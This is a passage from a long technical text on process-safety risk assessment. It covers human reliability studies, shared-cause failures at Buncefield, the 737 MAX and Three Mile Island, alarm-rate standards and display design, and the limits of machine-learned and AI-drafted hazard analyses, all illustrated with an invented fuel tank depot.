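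The truck unloading arm was harder to assess. The team with the highest estimate had split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure rates existed only for the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and these guesses dominated the result. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic. It may be, but this team had also considered driver and operator errors most explicitly, and a published rate for broken arms may not cover those errors.

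The truck's tank is also an outlier in Lauridsen and colleagues' figures, although they present the truck arm as the only one remaining. The spread of estimates for the tank grew because one team's second estimate was more than 600 times its first.

The teams agreed much better on which accidents were more likely. In the first round, all six teams that estimated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as least likely, and four ranked the ship unloading arm as most likely. The seventh team instead counted the independent barriers that would have to fail. It reached almost the opposite order, with the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship arm among the least likely. Counting barriers does not measure how strong each one is, so a reviewer should not be reassured to read that a tank has "three layers of protection".

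Risk estimates that vary widely can still be good enough for some decisions. For accidents with a frequency of one in 100,000 years, the six teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. These estimates assumed an invented, deliberately dense population. The Dutch limit at that frequency was 10, so every team found the plant unacceptable. With a limit of 200, the result would have depended on which team did the analysis.

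An analyst's own error margins are a poor guide to how much results vary between teams. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which the margins that individual teams gave were significantly narrower than the differences between teams. The ASSURANCE exercise did not analyse human and managerial factors in detail, so results from models that include operators may well vary more.

### Agreement with real crews

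Two teams can agree and both be wrong, so the next check is to compare predictions with behaviour. In *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its partners tested human reliability analysis (HRA) this way. Fourteen licensed crews handled simulated accidents at the Halden reactor project in Norway, while 13 teams of analysts, using various methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at 15 defined tasks. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing the crews' results.

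Each of the two accidents had an easy and a hard version. In the first accident, a tube bursts inside a steam generator, and the crew must work out which generator is damaged and isolate it. All 14 crews managed this in the easy version. In the hard version, the radiation readings that normally identify the damaged generator had failed, and seven crews did not complete the task as defined. In the second accident, the steam generators lose their water supply. In the hard version, two of the three water level readings were false. Some crews had the level trends in front of them but were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water that they noticed nothing abnormal.

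The analysts' predictions had several weaknesses:

- **Too low for the hardest tasks.** Some analysts treated diagnosis as finished once the crew had chosen a procedure, or left it out. Others described the difficulties correctly but hardly changed their numbers.
- **Often in the wrong order.** Many analyses did not rank the tasks by how hard the crews found them, and some gave very easy and very hard tasks probabilities less than ten times apart.
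- **Not reliably cautious.** No method was consistently high or consistently low, so a reviewer cannot assume that a particular method errs on the safe side.

*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a conference paper, describes the spread of calculated and experimental results as "close to three digits", presumably a factor of nearly 1,000.

The analysts overestimated dependence. When water is lost, the crew can cool the reactor by injecting water into it and releasing steam, a method called bleed and feed. Every crew that failed to start this before the steam generators dried out still started it before the core would have been damaged. Most analysts had used THERP's dependence formulas and predicted a higher chance of a second failure. Yang and Park's students showed more dependence than THERP's moderate level, which seems to conflict with the Halden result.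 The results may differ because the Halden crews received new information between the two attempts, as the plant's condition changed and the procedures led them to new steps. The depot operator gets no new information from a stuck gauge, so a reviewer should not use the Halden result to justify a lower figure for the tank.

Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, ran a smaller test with four crews at an American plant. Nine teams of analysts used four methods, with at least two teams on each, so the researchers could separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Unlike in the Halden study, the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Their predictions were closer together than those in the Halden study, and most followed the order of difficulty.

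Some of this agreement was accidental. Forester and colleagues found that some teams reached similar totals for different reasons. In some cases, one team attributed the risk mainly to diagnosis and another to carrying out the action. A depot would improve its displays to address the first problem but might relabel its valves to address the second. A reviewer therefore has to compare the reasons as well as the totals. The visits also caused some disagreement, because the interviews left analysts with different impressions.

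Simulators can test large error probabilities but not small ones. If all 14 crews succeed, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 19 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. With four crews, it could be 53 per cent. The depot would need 29 realistic exercises in a row without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that its operators fail less than 1 time in 10, and 299 to show that they fail less than 1 time in 100.

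### Failures that share a cause

The estimate of 0.0002 overfills a year for the invented tank depends on the alarm having its own sensor. Suppose a reviewer traces the wiring and finds that the alarm takes its reading from the gauge. The operator would then get no warning when the gauge sticks, so the probability of failing to respond would be 1, however good the training and displays are.

| Condition | Gauge sticks (times a year) | Operator fails | Trip fails | Overfills a year |
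|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm has its own sensor | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Alarm reads the gauge | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Alarm reads the gauge, and nobody has tested the trip for five years | 0.2 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.016 |

Sharing the gauge makes overfills ten times as frequent. Among 500 such tanks, there would be one overfill a year instead of one every ten years.

The last row involves a fault that stays hidden. Ale and Slater use Buncefield to show that a rarely used high-level safeguard can be out of action for a long time before anyone needs it and finds out. In the earlier fault tree, equipment faults contributed 0.008 of the trip's 0.01 probability of failure. If the depot tests the trip once a year, a fault stays hidden for six months on average, so 0.008 implies about 0.016 faults a year. After five years without a test, the chance that a fault has arisen is nearly 0.08. A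 reviewer should therefore ask for the test records before accepting the 0.01.

Buncefield in 2005 had both a shared gauge and a disabled switch. Its gauge stuck at a rate of about 56 times a year, so entering 1 in both remaining columns gives 56 overfills a year. That is plainly too many, because the depot did not have an overflow every week.

Factors outside the event tree prevented most of the overfills. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge, and they set their alarm clock, so the depot was in effect relying on people noticing. On other occasions there was probably room in the tank, or nobody was filling it. An analyst who treated the safeguards as independent would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk. Correcting that error but ignoring the supervisors would have led to a large overestimate.

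A reviewer can look for shared causes by assuming that each initiating event has happened and following its effects through every safeguard. The safeguards may depend on the same sensor, power supply, contractor or test. They may also depend on the same belief, for example when the operator and the supervisor both think the tank has room.

### What the model expects of people

Ale and Slater name the Boeing 737 MAX among aircraft that one failure could bring down. Its MCAS software could push the nose down by moving part of the tail, and it relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

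In its safety analysis, Boeing considered that MCAS might move the tail when it should not. It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, correct it with the controls, and if necessary use a procedure they already knew for a runaway tail. American accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by reproducing the movement, but not the sensor fault behind it. In the accidents, the fault also made the captain's and co-pilot's instruments disagree and set off a false stall warning that shook the control column. A congressional inquiry later found that pilots were expected to react in four seconds and that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten.

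The assumption could have been sound for the movement alone. But the faulty sensor both triggered the software and set off misleading alarms, so the event and the pilots' failure to respond shared a cause. An analyst who multiplied the chance of a sensor fault by the ordinary chance of a slow response would have missed this.

Ale and Slater also say that people ignored earlier failures because those failures had not led to accidents. The day before the first crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they regained control and landed safely. Their entry in the technical log left out some of the worst symptoms, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

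The tank model assumes that the operator takes six minutes on average to respond, with a standard deviation of two minutes. A fair test would be to freeze the gauge display at 80 per cent during an exercise, sound the alarm without notice on a busy shift, and measure the response time. Someone else would have to watch the real level during the test. Announcing an alarm test and timing how fast the operator closes the valve would repeat Boeing's mistake.

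### Ale and Slater's objections

Ale and Slater argued in 2023 that better models may not make anyone safer. Their first argument is that failure data usually lack a denominator, because hardly anyone counts successful attempts. Railways record every train that passes a red signal and can count the trains that stop at one, but Ale and Slater think that counting whole journeys, which would give a risk per journey, is difficult and expensive, if not impossible. Most failure data are therefore given as failures per year, so a depot that halves its number of fillings can look safer without improving anything.

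This is less of a problem at a depot, where the control system can easily count fillings, alarms and valve closures. Counting the times an operator sensed trouble and quietly prevented it is much harder, and experience at Buncefield suggests that this number may matter most.

They also warn that a model becomes as hard to understand as the system it copies. As interactions, people and feedback are added, the model behaves more like the real plant, until analysts need a second, simpler model to explain the first. This is a serious problem for a reviewer, who can check every line of the tank's event tree in ten minutes but could not do the same for a network as large as CATS, Ale's own model. A large model can still be worth having, but the reviewer should ask for a version of its main result small enough to check by hand.

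Ale and Slater argue that a faithful simulation will normally not show a failure, because real systems normally don't fail. An analyst can simulate centuries of operation to look for rare failures, but at 0.0002 overfills a year, the tank's simulation would need to cover about 15,000 years for a 95 per cent chance of at least one overfill.

Analysts can partly solve this problem by starting every run with the gauge already stuck. About one run in 1,000 then ends in an overfill, which gives them plenty of overfills to study. However, this works only for faults that somebody has thought of, so it doesn't help analysts find unsuspected paths.

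Ale and Slater's last objection concerns managers. They list disasters in which people at the top knew that someone had broken a basic safety principle: the 737 MAX crashes, a fire at a detention centre at Schiphol airport, and the Grenfell Tower fire in London, which followed several earlier cladding fires and killed 72 people. In another example, just before a decision on sending liquefied petroleum gas by train through a city's station, experts showed Dutch decision-makers what an exploding gas tanker would do to the city centre and were accused of scaremongering.

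A risk model gave a clear and alarming estimate before the second 737 MAX crash, but this was not enough to prevent it. After the first crash, the American aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The regulator kept the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on a change, relying on a notice that reminded pilots of the procedure. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

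But the list of disasters has the same flaw that Ale and Slater find in accident data. It includes only warnings that people ignored and that came true. When managers act on a warning and nothing happens, nobody holds an inquiry, so the list cannot show how often models change decisions. The disasters still show that a company should decide beforehand what it will do if the estimate exceeds a certain figure, and who has the authority to stop the work.

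### Why model at all

Ale and Slater want companies to keep using risk models, and they object to calling fault trees obsolete. The accidents they list involved breaches of old engineering rules, such as never letting a single failure cause a disaster, and a simple fault tree is good at exposing such breaches.

Models are also better at comparing options than at predicting frequencies, because many of the errors cancel out in a comparison. Suppose the depot whose alarm takes its signal from the gauge can make only one change. The table gives the result for a well-equipped operator and for the badly trained one with poor displays and high stress.

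| Change | Overfills a year if the operator misses 1 alarm in 10 | Overfills a year if the operator misses 73 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Second sensor on the trip | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Separate sensor for the alarm | 0.0002 | 0.0015 |

The separate alarm sensor is better in both columns, so the company can buy it without settling which error probability is right. If the gauge sticks ten times as often as the analyst thought, every figure rises tenfold and the ranking of the options stays the same. The right-hand column also shows that the new sensor achieves little unless the depot improves the operator's training and displays. A reviewer can ask for this kind of table in any analysis, with the most uncertain input set to its lowest and highest plausible values. If the preferred option changes between the two, the company needs better data before it decides.

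*The Full Set* (Slater, 2025) goes further than Slater's article with Ale and proposes combining the main methods. Fault trees and human reliability analysis would supply the numbers, Leveson's control structure would show who governs what, and FRAM would show how ordinary variations combine. Slater expects AI to speed up the work while experts check it. The paper does not test the combination, and a single model containing everything would face the objection about intractable models.

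The methods can correct each other, though, when analysts use them one after another. On the invented pipeline, the control structure showed that nobody tells the third depot when another closes its valve. FRAM showed that this matters if it coincides with a slow shift handover. The event tree included neither. Suppose the two coincide in 1 filling in 2,500, or 0.08 times a year, and the tank then fills past its planned level. At the faster flow, the operator fails to respond to the alarm with a probability of about 0.24, and the trip still fails 1 time in 100. That gives 0.08 × 0.24 × 0.01, or about 0.00019 overfills a year, almost as many as the stuck gauge causes, so a model built from the equipment list alone would have missed nearly half the risk.

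### The alignment variable

Risk equations do not usually have a term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, propose adding one for systems in which AI assists operators. They multiply the usual scenarios, likelihoods and consequences by a number above 0 and up to 2, which they call socio-technical alignment. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a value below 1 reduces it to reflect a good fit, and a value above 1 increases it to reflect a poor fit. The number combines a technical part (such as whether the AI system's limits are clear), a human part (such as competence and trust) and an organisational part (such as safety culture).

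Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system warns operators if leaking hydrogen is about to reach a flammable concentration, so they can act before an automatic shutdown. The designers then add one component to monitor the AI system and another to check its input data. A conventional analysis would normally show lower risk, because the AI system misses fewer leaks. But Flehmig and colleagues point out that operators may now have to handle conflicting outputs from the AI system and its monitor, and may respond worse if nobody has trained them for it.

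The variable is a poor way to answer that question, though the question is worth asking of any design. The variable can at most double the risk, whereas poor displays, stress and lack of training together made the tank operator's failure 66 times as likely as under nominal conditions, and a shared gauge raised the frequency of overfills tenfold. It may also count training and displays twice, since human reliability methods already adjust for them. Because it is a single multiplier for the whole system, it does not show which safeguard is weak.

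Flehmig and colleagues give no formula for combining the variable's three parts, and they acknowledge that their example does not validate the variable. They also accept that the traditional equation can include these influences indirectly. It would be better to include them that way, by changing the probabilities that operators understand the warning and that they act on it. The Norwegian and Dutch models with management factors already do roughly this. The three parts are still useful as headings for a reviewer's questions.

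### Risk estimates learned from data

The hydrogen warning system comes from a 2023 study by Nicola Paltrinieri, a safety researcher in Norway, and colleagues. According to Flehmig and colleagues, it predicts whether the concentration of hydrogen 200 seconds later will be above the lower limit at which the gas can burn. This task suits machine learning well because each prediction proves right or wrong within minutes, so the developers can count the errors.

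An accident frequency is much harder to learn from records than a common equipment fault. If 500 tanks each overfill an average of 0.0002 times a year, ten years of records will contain about one overfill, and no method can learn much from a single example. The same records would contain about 1,000 stuck gauges, so a company could train a system to spot a sticking gauge, test that system thoroughly, and put the result into an ordinary event tree. If a supplier offers a learned estimate of the overfill frequency itself, the reviewer should ask how many overfills the system learned from.

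The data can also mislead. Ale and Slater describe a Dutch tax office program that selected its own indicators of fraud in claims for childcare allowance. The program linked fraud to low-income single parents of colour, and the office wrongly stopped payments to about 30,000 people. The office had ignored a consultant's advice to monitor the program continuously. Ale and Slater think simple statistics, with variables the office chose itself, would have served it better.

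At a depot, the equivalent mistake might be to train the system only on reported faults. It would then rate the sites that report honestly as the most dangerous. David Demortain is similarly wary of excessive ambitions for turning risk into data in his chapter on models that predict the toxicity of chemicals, in Le Coze and Antonsen's *Safety in the Digital Age*.

### Hazard analyses written by AI

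Language models can now draft a hazard analysis in minutes. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects the results of earlier tests. In one, 64 per cent of the responses contained something useful. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. Four models used to automate HAZOP, another standard method, produced valid scenarios only 19 to 37 per cent of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a company would get today.

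Siddique's main concern would remain even if the model improved. Engineers who start from an AI system's list tend to check what is on it instead of looking for what is missing, and they may drop a hazard they identified themselves because the system did not mention it. Managers who see a draft within minutes may also cut the time for analysis. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which people with AI assistance did 19 percentage points worse than those without it on tasks beyond the system's ability.

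Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work between an analyst and an AI system, using a formula for each. Siddique assumes that the analyst alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and the AI system 65 per cent.

| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI system writes the list and a person reviews it | 68% |
| People and the AI system work separately, then merge their lists | 88% |
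| People do the analysis and the AI system only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| A person writes the list and the AI system looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique acknowledges that the inputs behind these percentages were chosen for illustration, not measured. The second row also assumes three analysts, while the first and last assume one. Siddique makes an arithmetical error in writing that reviewing an AI system's list does no harm once the system finds 74 per cent of the hazards; the paper's formula gives 84 per cent. A system that found 90 per cent would raise the first row to 91 per cent, better than the analyst alone, so the ranking depends heavily on how many of the hazards the AI system finds.

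Writing the human list first takes a few hours and preserves the knowledge that the AI system is least likely to have. Operators at the third depot know about the slow handover, and they are more likely to mention it on a blank sheet than while checking an existing list of 40 hazards. The AI system can then search for gaps, and may well find hazards that the depot's staff have stopped noticing. If the list records who or what proposed each hazard, a reviewer can see whether people added hazards of their own or only edited the AI system's.

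A company can also measure how much its own process finds instead of assuming a percentage. It can take several near misses, give the analysts and the AI system only the documents that existed before each one, and count how many near misses each identifies. The cases should be unpublished, because any current model's training data will include accounts of well-known accidents such as Buncefield.

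### What a model can settle

Whether a risk model is enough to settle a decision depends mostly on how the margin compares with the model's likely error, and on who has the information the model lacks.

| Decision | What the model can do | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two safeguards to buy | Settle it, if the order holds across the plausible inputs | Operators confirm that the safeguard would work on a real shift |
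| Whether two safeguards are independent | Show how much it matters if they are not | Technicians and operators know what the safeguards share |
| Whether the risk is below a legal limit | Settle it only if the estimate is well clear of the limit, perhaps by a factor of 100 or more | Managers and regulators decide what to do about a close result |
| Whether the list of hazards is complete | Very little | Operators describe what nearly went wrong |
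| Whether to carry on filling tonight | Give the average risk of a filling | The operator judges whether tonight is average |

The last decision comes up most often. With the alarm on the shared gauge, the model predicts 0.002 overfills in 200 fillings, or one in 100,000 fillings. Suppose the reading looks slightly wrong tonight, and the operator thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the gauge has stuck. If it has, the only remaining safeguard is a trip that fails 1 time in 100, so carrying on without a check brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of an overfill. This is 100 times the average, although the annual figure in the safety report has not changed. The operator should stop the transfer and have someone measure the level by hand.

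## Equipping operators to judge the state of the whole system

The tank operator can reach that decision only if something gives them reason to doubt the gauge. To connect a local reading with the risk to a whole system, operators need an accurate picture of its state, a visible boundary of safe operation, enough time, the authority to stop, and people to consult. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979, the crew had the authority but an inaccurate picture of the plant's state, so they turned down the emergency cooling.

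### A light that showed the command

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the station's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling water rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically, all within seconds and as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

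At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the plant had added this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, so the misleading indicator was a safety improvement.

The operators also had no instrument that directly measured the water level over the core. The NRC explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so it had seemed not to need one. Staff relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that is connected to the cooling circuit and normally holds both water and steam. This worked as long as the water in the reactor did not boil. As the pressure fell, the water boiled and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there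 rose while the reactor was losing water.

Two emergency pumps had started automatically and were delivering about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control. When they saw the level rise, they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. This would have been sensible if the reactor had held too much water, but it held too little, and its core suffered severe damage.

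| Reading | What the crew took it to mean | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Light for the relief valve | The valve has closed | The valve was open |
| Rising level in the pressurizer | The reactor has plenty of water | Steam was pushing water out of the reactor |
| Hot pipe below the relief valve | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening | Steam and water were still escaping |
| Violent shaking of the main pumps | The pumps may break, so switch them off | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

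The operators could have recognized the fault from the hot pipe, since one procedure named 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a valve had been allowed to leak for some time, so they were used to readings close to 200°F, and the temperature was useless as a warning.

Other investigators blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have stayed relatively minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but thought that this did not explain the fundamental causes. The best support for its view is an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and a different crew also interfered with the emergency cooling because the pressurizer level was rising. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal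 memo that at full power the core might well have been uncovered. The President's Commission found that neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had told other plants how to respond correctly.

It is still uncertain who thought of closing the backup valve at Three Mile Island. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to try. An engineer from the manufacturer had asked about the backup valve on a conference call shortly after 6 a.m. The idea may well have come from someone who, unlike the crew, had not spent two hours believing that the relief valve was shut.

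Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". On the invented tank, a lamp wired to the "close" button would repeat the mistake at Three Mile Island. A switch on the valve would show whether the valve had moved, but not whether debris was holding it slightly open. The operator needs to know whether petrol has stopped coming in, and a flow meter in the inlet would show this.

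### How many alarms one person can handle

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind. One operator, Craig Faust, later testified that he had wanted to throw the alarm panel away.

An alarm should indicate a problem that requires the operator to act. The usual limits on alarm frequency come from the international standard IEC 62682, which closely matches the American ISA-18.2, and from EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles these limits for large plants with a central control room.

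| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| New alarms per operator in ten minutes, on average | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Below 1% | Above 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent | Below 1% | Above 5% |
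| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | Far from that split |

These figures come from older editions, so a company should check its targets against IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The EEMUA guide also covers remote control rooms and plant spread over a wide area, such as the pipeline in the invented example.

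The first limit is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act, and see the process respond. In *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, VanCamp gives 12 alarms an hour as the most one operator can manage over the long term. VanCamp, who worked for a supplier of control systems, adds that the limits rest largely on committee members' practical experience and need more research. One limit is plainly unrealistic for a small plant. If 194 sources all alarmed equally often, any ten of them would produce just over 5 per cent of all alarms, which already counts as poor. VanCamp more usefully treats 20 per cent as the sign of a problem.

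To measure an alarm system, a company counts the new alarms shown to each operator in ten-minute blocks, leaving out acknowledgements and messages that a condition has cleared. An alarm flood begins with a block of more than ten alarms and ends with a block of fewer than five. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA 191* (2014) recommends measuring normal running and upsets separately. For normal running, the company averages the count per block. For upsets, it averages the counts from each day's worst block over the month.

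Alarm records from an ammonia plant show why the separation matters. *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict Chattering Alarms* (Tamascelli, Arslan et al., 2020) analyses 26,473 alarm events from just over four months. More than 96 per cent occurred within one month, and ten of the 194 sources produced over 80 per cent. *A Data-driven Approach to Improve Control Room Operators' Response* (Tamascelli, Scarponi et al., 2021) reports that a total power failure forced an emergency shutdown during that month.

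The plant averaged about nine events an hour over the whole period, but about 35 an hour in the busy month and about one every two hours the rest of the time. The log includes acknowledgements and recoveries, so new alarms were less frequent than this. A manager who saw only the overall average, which looks manageable, would have missed the month in which operators most needed the alarm system.

### Repairing an alarm system

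The IChemE Safety Centre advises existing plants to start with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, because fixing a few of them removes much of the load. Combined with VanCamp's remedies, its advice gives this order of work:

1. Write down what counts as an alarm and how to set priorities. Otherwise the system will deteriorate again.
2. Fix the most frequent sources, which at the ammonia plant means ten instruments or control functions. Many of these alarms chatter, meaning that they switch on and off repeatedly, and a short delay or a gap between the "on" and "off" levels usually cures this.
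3. Remove duplicates. If a pump stops, the operator needs one alarm, not three for the pump, the flow and the pressure.
4. Clear alarms that stay on for days, such as those on idle equipment.
5. Measure again. If the rates are still too high, or too many alarms have high priority, review every alarm together with the operators.
6. For floods, add logic that adjusts the alarms to the state of the plant. A low-flow alarm is true but useless when the whole plant has shut down.

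*OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical processes with AI agents, starts a high alarm when the reading reaches a limit L and clears it only when the reading falls below L − h. The gap h is called hysteresis. If L is 90 per cent of the tank and h is 0.5 percentage points, ripples on the surface cannot set off the alarm again until the level has dropped below 89.5 per cent.

During this clean-up, nobody should suppress an alarm that the company counts as a safeguard against a major accident, or move its limit, just to improve the monthly figures. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers these alarms, which need more documentation, training and testing than ordinary ones. If the company claims that the alarm and the operator's response cut the risk more than tenfold, the whole chain has to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems.

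Machine learning added less to the ammonia study than its scores suggest. The researchers first calculated how badly each alarm would chatter over the next hour:

chattering index = sum over all intervals r of (share of intervals lasting r seconds ÷ r)

An alarm that repeats every 20 seconds scores 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05, and the researchers counted any score of 0.05 or higher as chattering. The index is unreliable when there are few alarms. An alarm that repeats after 4 seconds and then again after 50 minutes scores about 0.125, although it has hardly chattered.

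They then trained a neural network on three quarters of the events to predict which alarms would chatter. On the remaining quarter, it was right 93.7 per cent of the time and caught 92.6 per cent of the chattering alarms. But they had shuffled the events before dividing them, so alarms from the same burst could appear in both parts, and the test does not show how well the network would predict the next upset. In Nicola Paltrinieri's chapter in Le Coze and Antonsen's book, a simple linear model did as well on the same data. A plain count is enough to find the ten worst sources.

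In the 2021 study, Tamascelli and colleagues tried to predict something more useful, whether an alarm would return within 30 minutes of an operator acknowledging it. Their model was 99.5 per cent accurate but found only 2 of the 41 alarms that returned in the test data. Always predicting "no" would have been almost as accurate. When they lowered the threshold for a warning from 0.5 to 0.012, the model caught 90 per cent of the returning alarms, and about one in three of its warnings was correct. They chose that threshold using the test data, so the model may do worse on other data. Acknowledging an alarm changes nothing in the process, so the prediction is a weak measure of whether the operator's response worked. Neither model had run on a live plant.

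### Displays that show the limits of the process

Reducing the number of alarms can also leave operators with less information. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the state of the plant. Better displays can provide the information lost when alarms are removed.

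An ordinary screen shows a diagram of the plant with a number beside each instrument, and the operator has to work out whether the numbers fit together. Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente proposed an alternative called ecological interface design. The designer starts with the purpose of the process and the physical laws that limit it, then draws the readings so that the operator can see when they are inconsistent with those laws or approach a limit.

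For the tank, the law is conservation of mass. The volume in the tank must equal the starting volume plus what has flowed in, minus what has flowed out. The screen could show two bars side by side, one from the gauge and one calculated from the flow meter, which would stop matching if the gauge stuck.

At Three Mile Island, the operators needed to judge pressure and temperature together, because water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls. A graph of the two with the boiling line drawn on it would have shown the reactor reaching that line five and a half minutes into the accident. The operators had both readings but had to combine them in their heads, and their training had not specifically covered the danger of boiling in the core. American regulators later required reactors to have a display of the margin to boiling.

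Experiments support these displays, mostly for unusual situations. Vicente and two colleagues had six people run a simulated pair of reservoirs almost daily for six months, three with an ecological display and three with a conventional one. The two groups had similar average times, but even after months of practice, people with the conventional display occasionally took nearly twice as long as usual. In a later experiment at Halden, licensed nuclear operators were more aware of the plant's state when they used ecological displays, mainly during events that the designers had not planned for.

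The largest reported gains come from a study by NOVA Chemicals and the ASM Consortium, an industry group. According to PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, operators with advanced displays detected abnormal situations before any alarm 48 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those with traditional displays. They handled 96 per cent of the situations successfully, compared with 70 per cent, and took 10.6 minutes instead of 18.1. These displays were not strictly ecological, so the study is better evidence for redesigning poor screens than for Vicente and Rasmussen's method.

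### Limits, handovers and the authority to stop

Written operating limits settle in advance what an operator should do when a reading reaches the boundary. American process safety rules require companies to record the safe upper and lower limits, the consequences of exceeding them, and the steps for getting back. For the tank, a short list would do:

| Condition | Action, without asking anyone |
|---|---|
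| The tank reaches its planned level | Close the valve |
| The gauge and the calculated level differ by more than 25 cubic metres | Close the valve, then have the level measured by hand |
| The high-level alarm sounds | Close the valve |
| Inflow exceeds 350 cubic metres an hour | Stay at the screen and work out the time left again |
| The trip is disabled or overdue for testing | Do not start filling |

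The last row matters because people get used to faulty safeguards. Nuclear plants have a similar rule. If certain safety equipment fails, the crew must restore it within a fixed time or shut the reactor down. A rule like that would have forced a decision about Buncefield's gauge long before it had stuck 14 times.

Operators also need to know about such faults when they come on shift. At Three Mile Island, two closed valves blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators for the first eight minutes. Staff had closed them for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed their position. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that its relief valve had been removed for maintenance. The resulting explosion and fires killed 167 people.

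A good handover takes place at the screen, in paid time, and covers every line, the plan for the shift, and any safeguard that is faulty or out of service. It would also help if incoming operators read the instruments and described the situation before hearing their colleague's account. Otherwise they may accept a mistake in that account, and the depot loses its best chance of an independent check.

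Piper Alpha also shows the danger of waiting for permission to stop production. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, shared its oil pipeline and kept pumping after the first explosion, which helped feed the fire. Their managers could see that Piper was burning but were reluctant to halt production on their own authority. The invented depots also share a pipeline, so the pipeline controller needs as much authority to stop the pumps as the depot operator has to close the valve.

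Under a workable rule, the operator on duty may stop the process whenever a written limit is reached or something seems wrong, and nobody may overrule or punish that decision. Restarting should need a second person. Managers can work out beforehand how much it is worth spending on a stop that may prove unnecessary. With the doubtful gauge, carrying on brought a 1 in 1,000 chance of an overfill. If an overfill would cost £50 million, the average loss from carrying on is £50,000, so any stop that costs less is worth making, even before counting possible deaths.

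The rule has to define "stop" carefully, because shutting off the wrong system can cause the accident. The crew at Three Mile Island could cut back the emergency pumps without permission. Afterwards, regulators told similar plants to keep these pumps running until specified readings showed that the reactor water was well below boiling point. Operators should therefore be free to start a protective system on suspicion, but need evidence before they turn one off. The rule is harder to define for a power grid, because a grid has no safe state in which everything is off, and a dispatcher who disconnects customers to save it does some harm.

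### When people use up the margin

People may be tempted to work closer to a boundary they can see. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive roughly constant, an idea called risk homeostasis. Rasmussen cites traffic studies in which drivers adapted to anti-lock brakes in ways that offset their benefit. By the same logic, a tank operator whose screen shows a 40-minute margin might leave the control room for 35 minutes.

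Rasmussen accepted that people adapt but doubted that they track anything as abstract as risk. In his view, they respond to how the process behaves as they near the point of losing control. Safety then depends on how easily they can recover near that point, and an improvement that makes loss of control more sudden can make them less safe. He added that working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that shrinks unpredictably under pressure.

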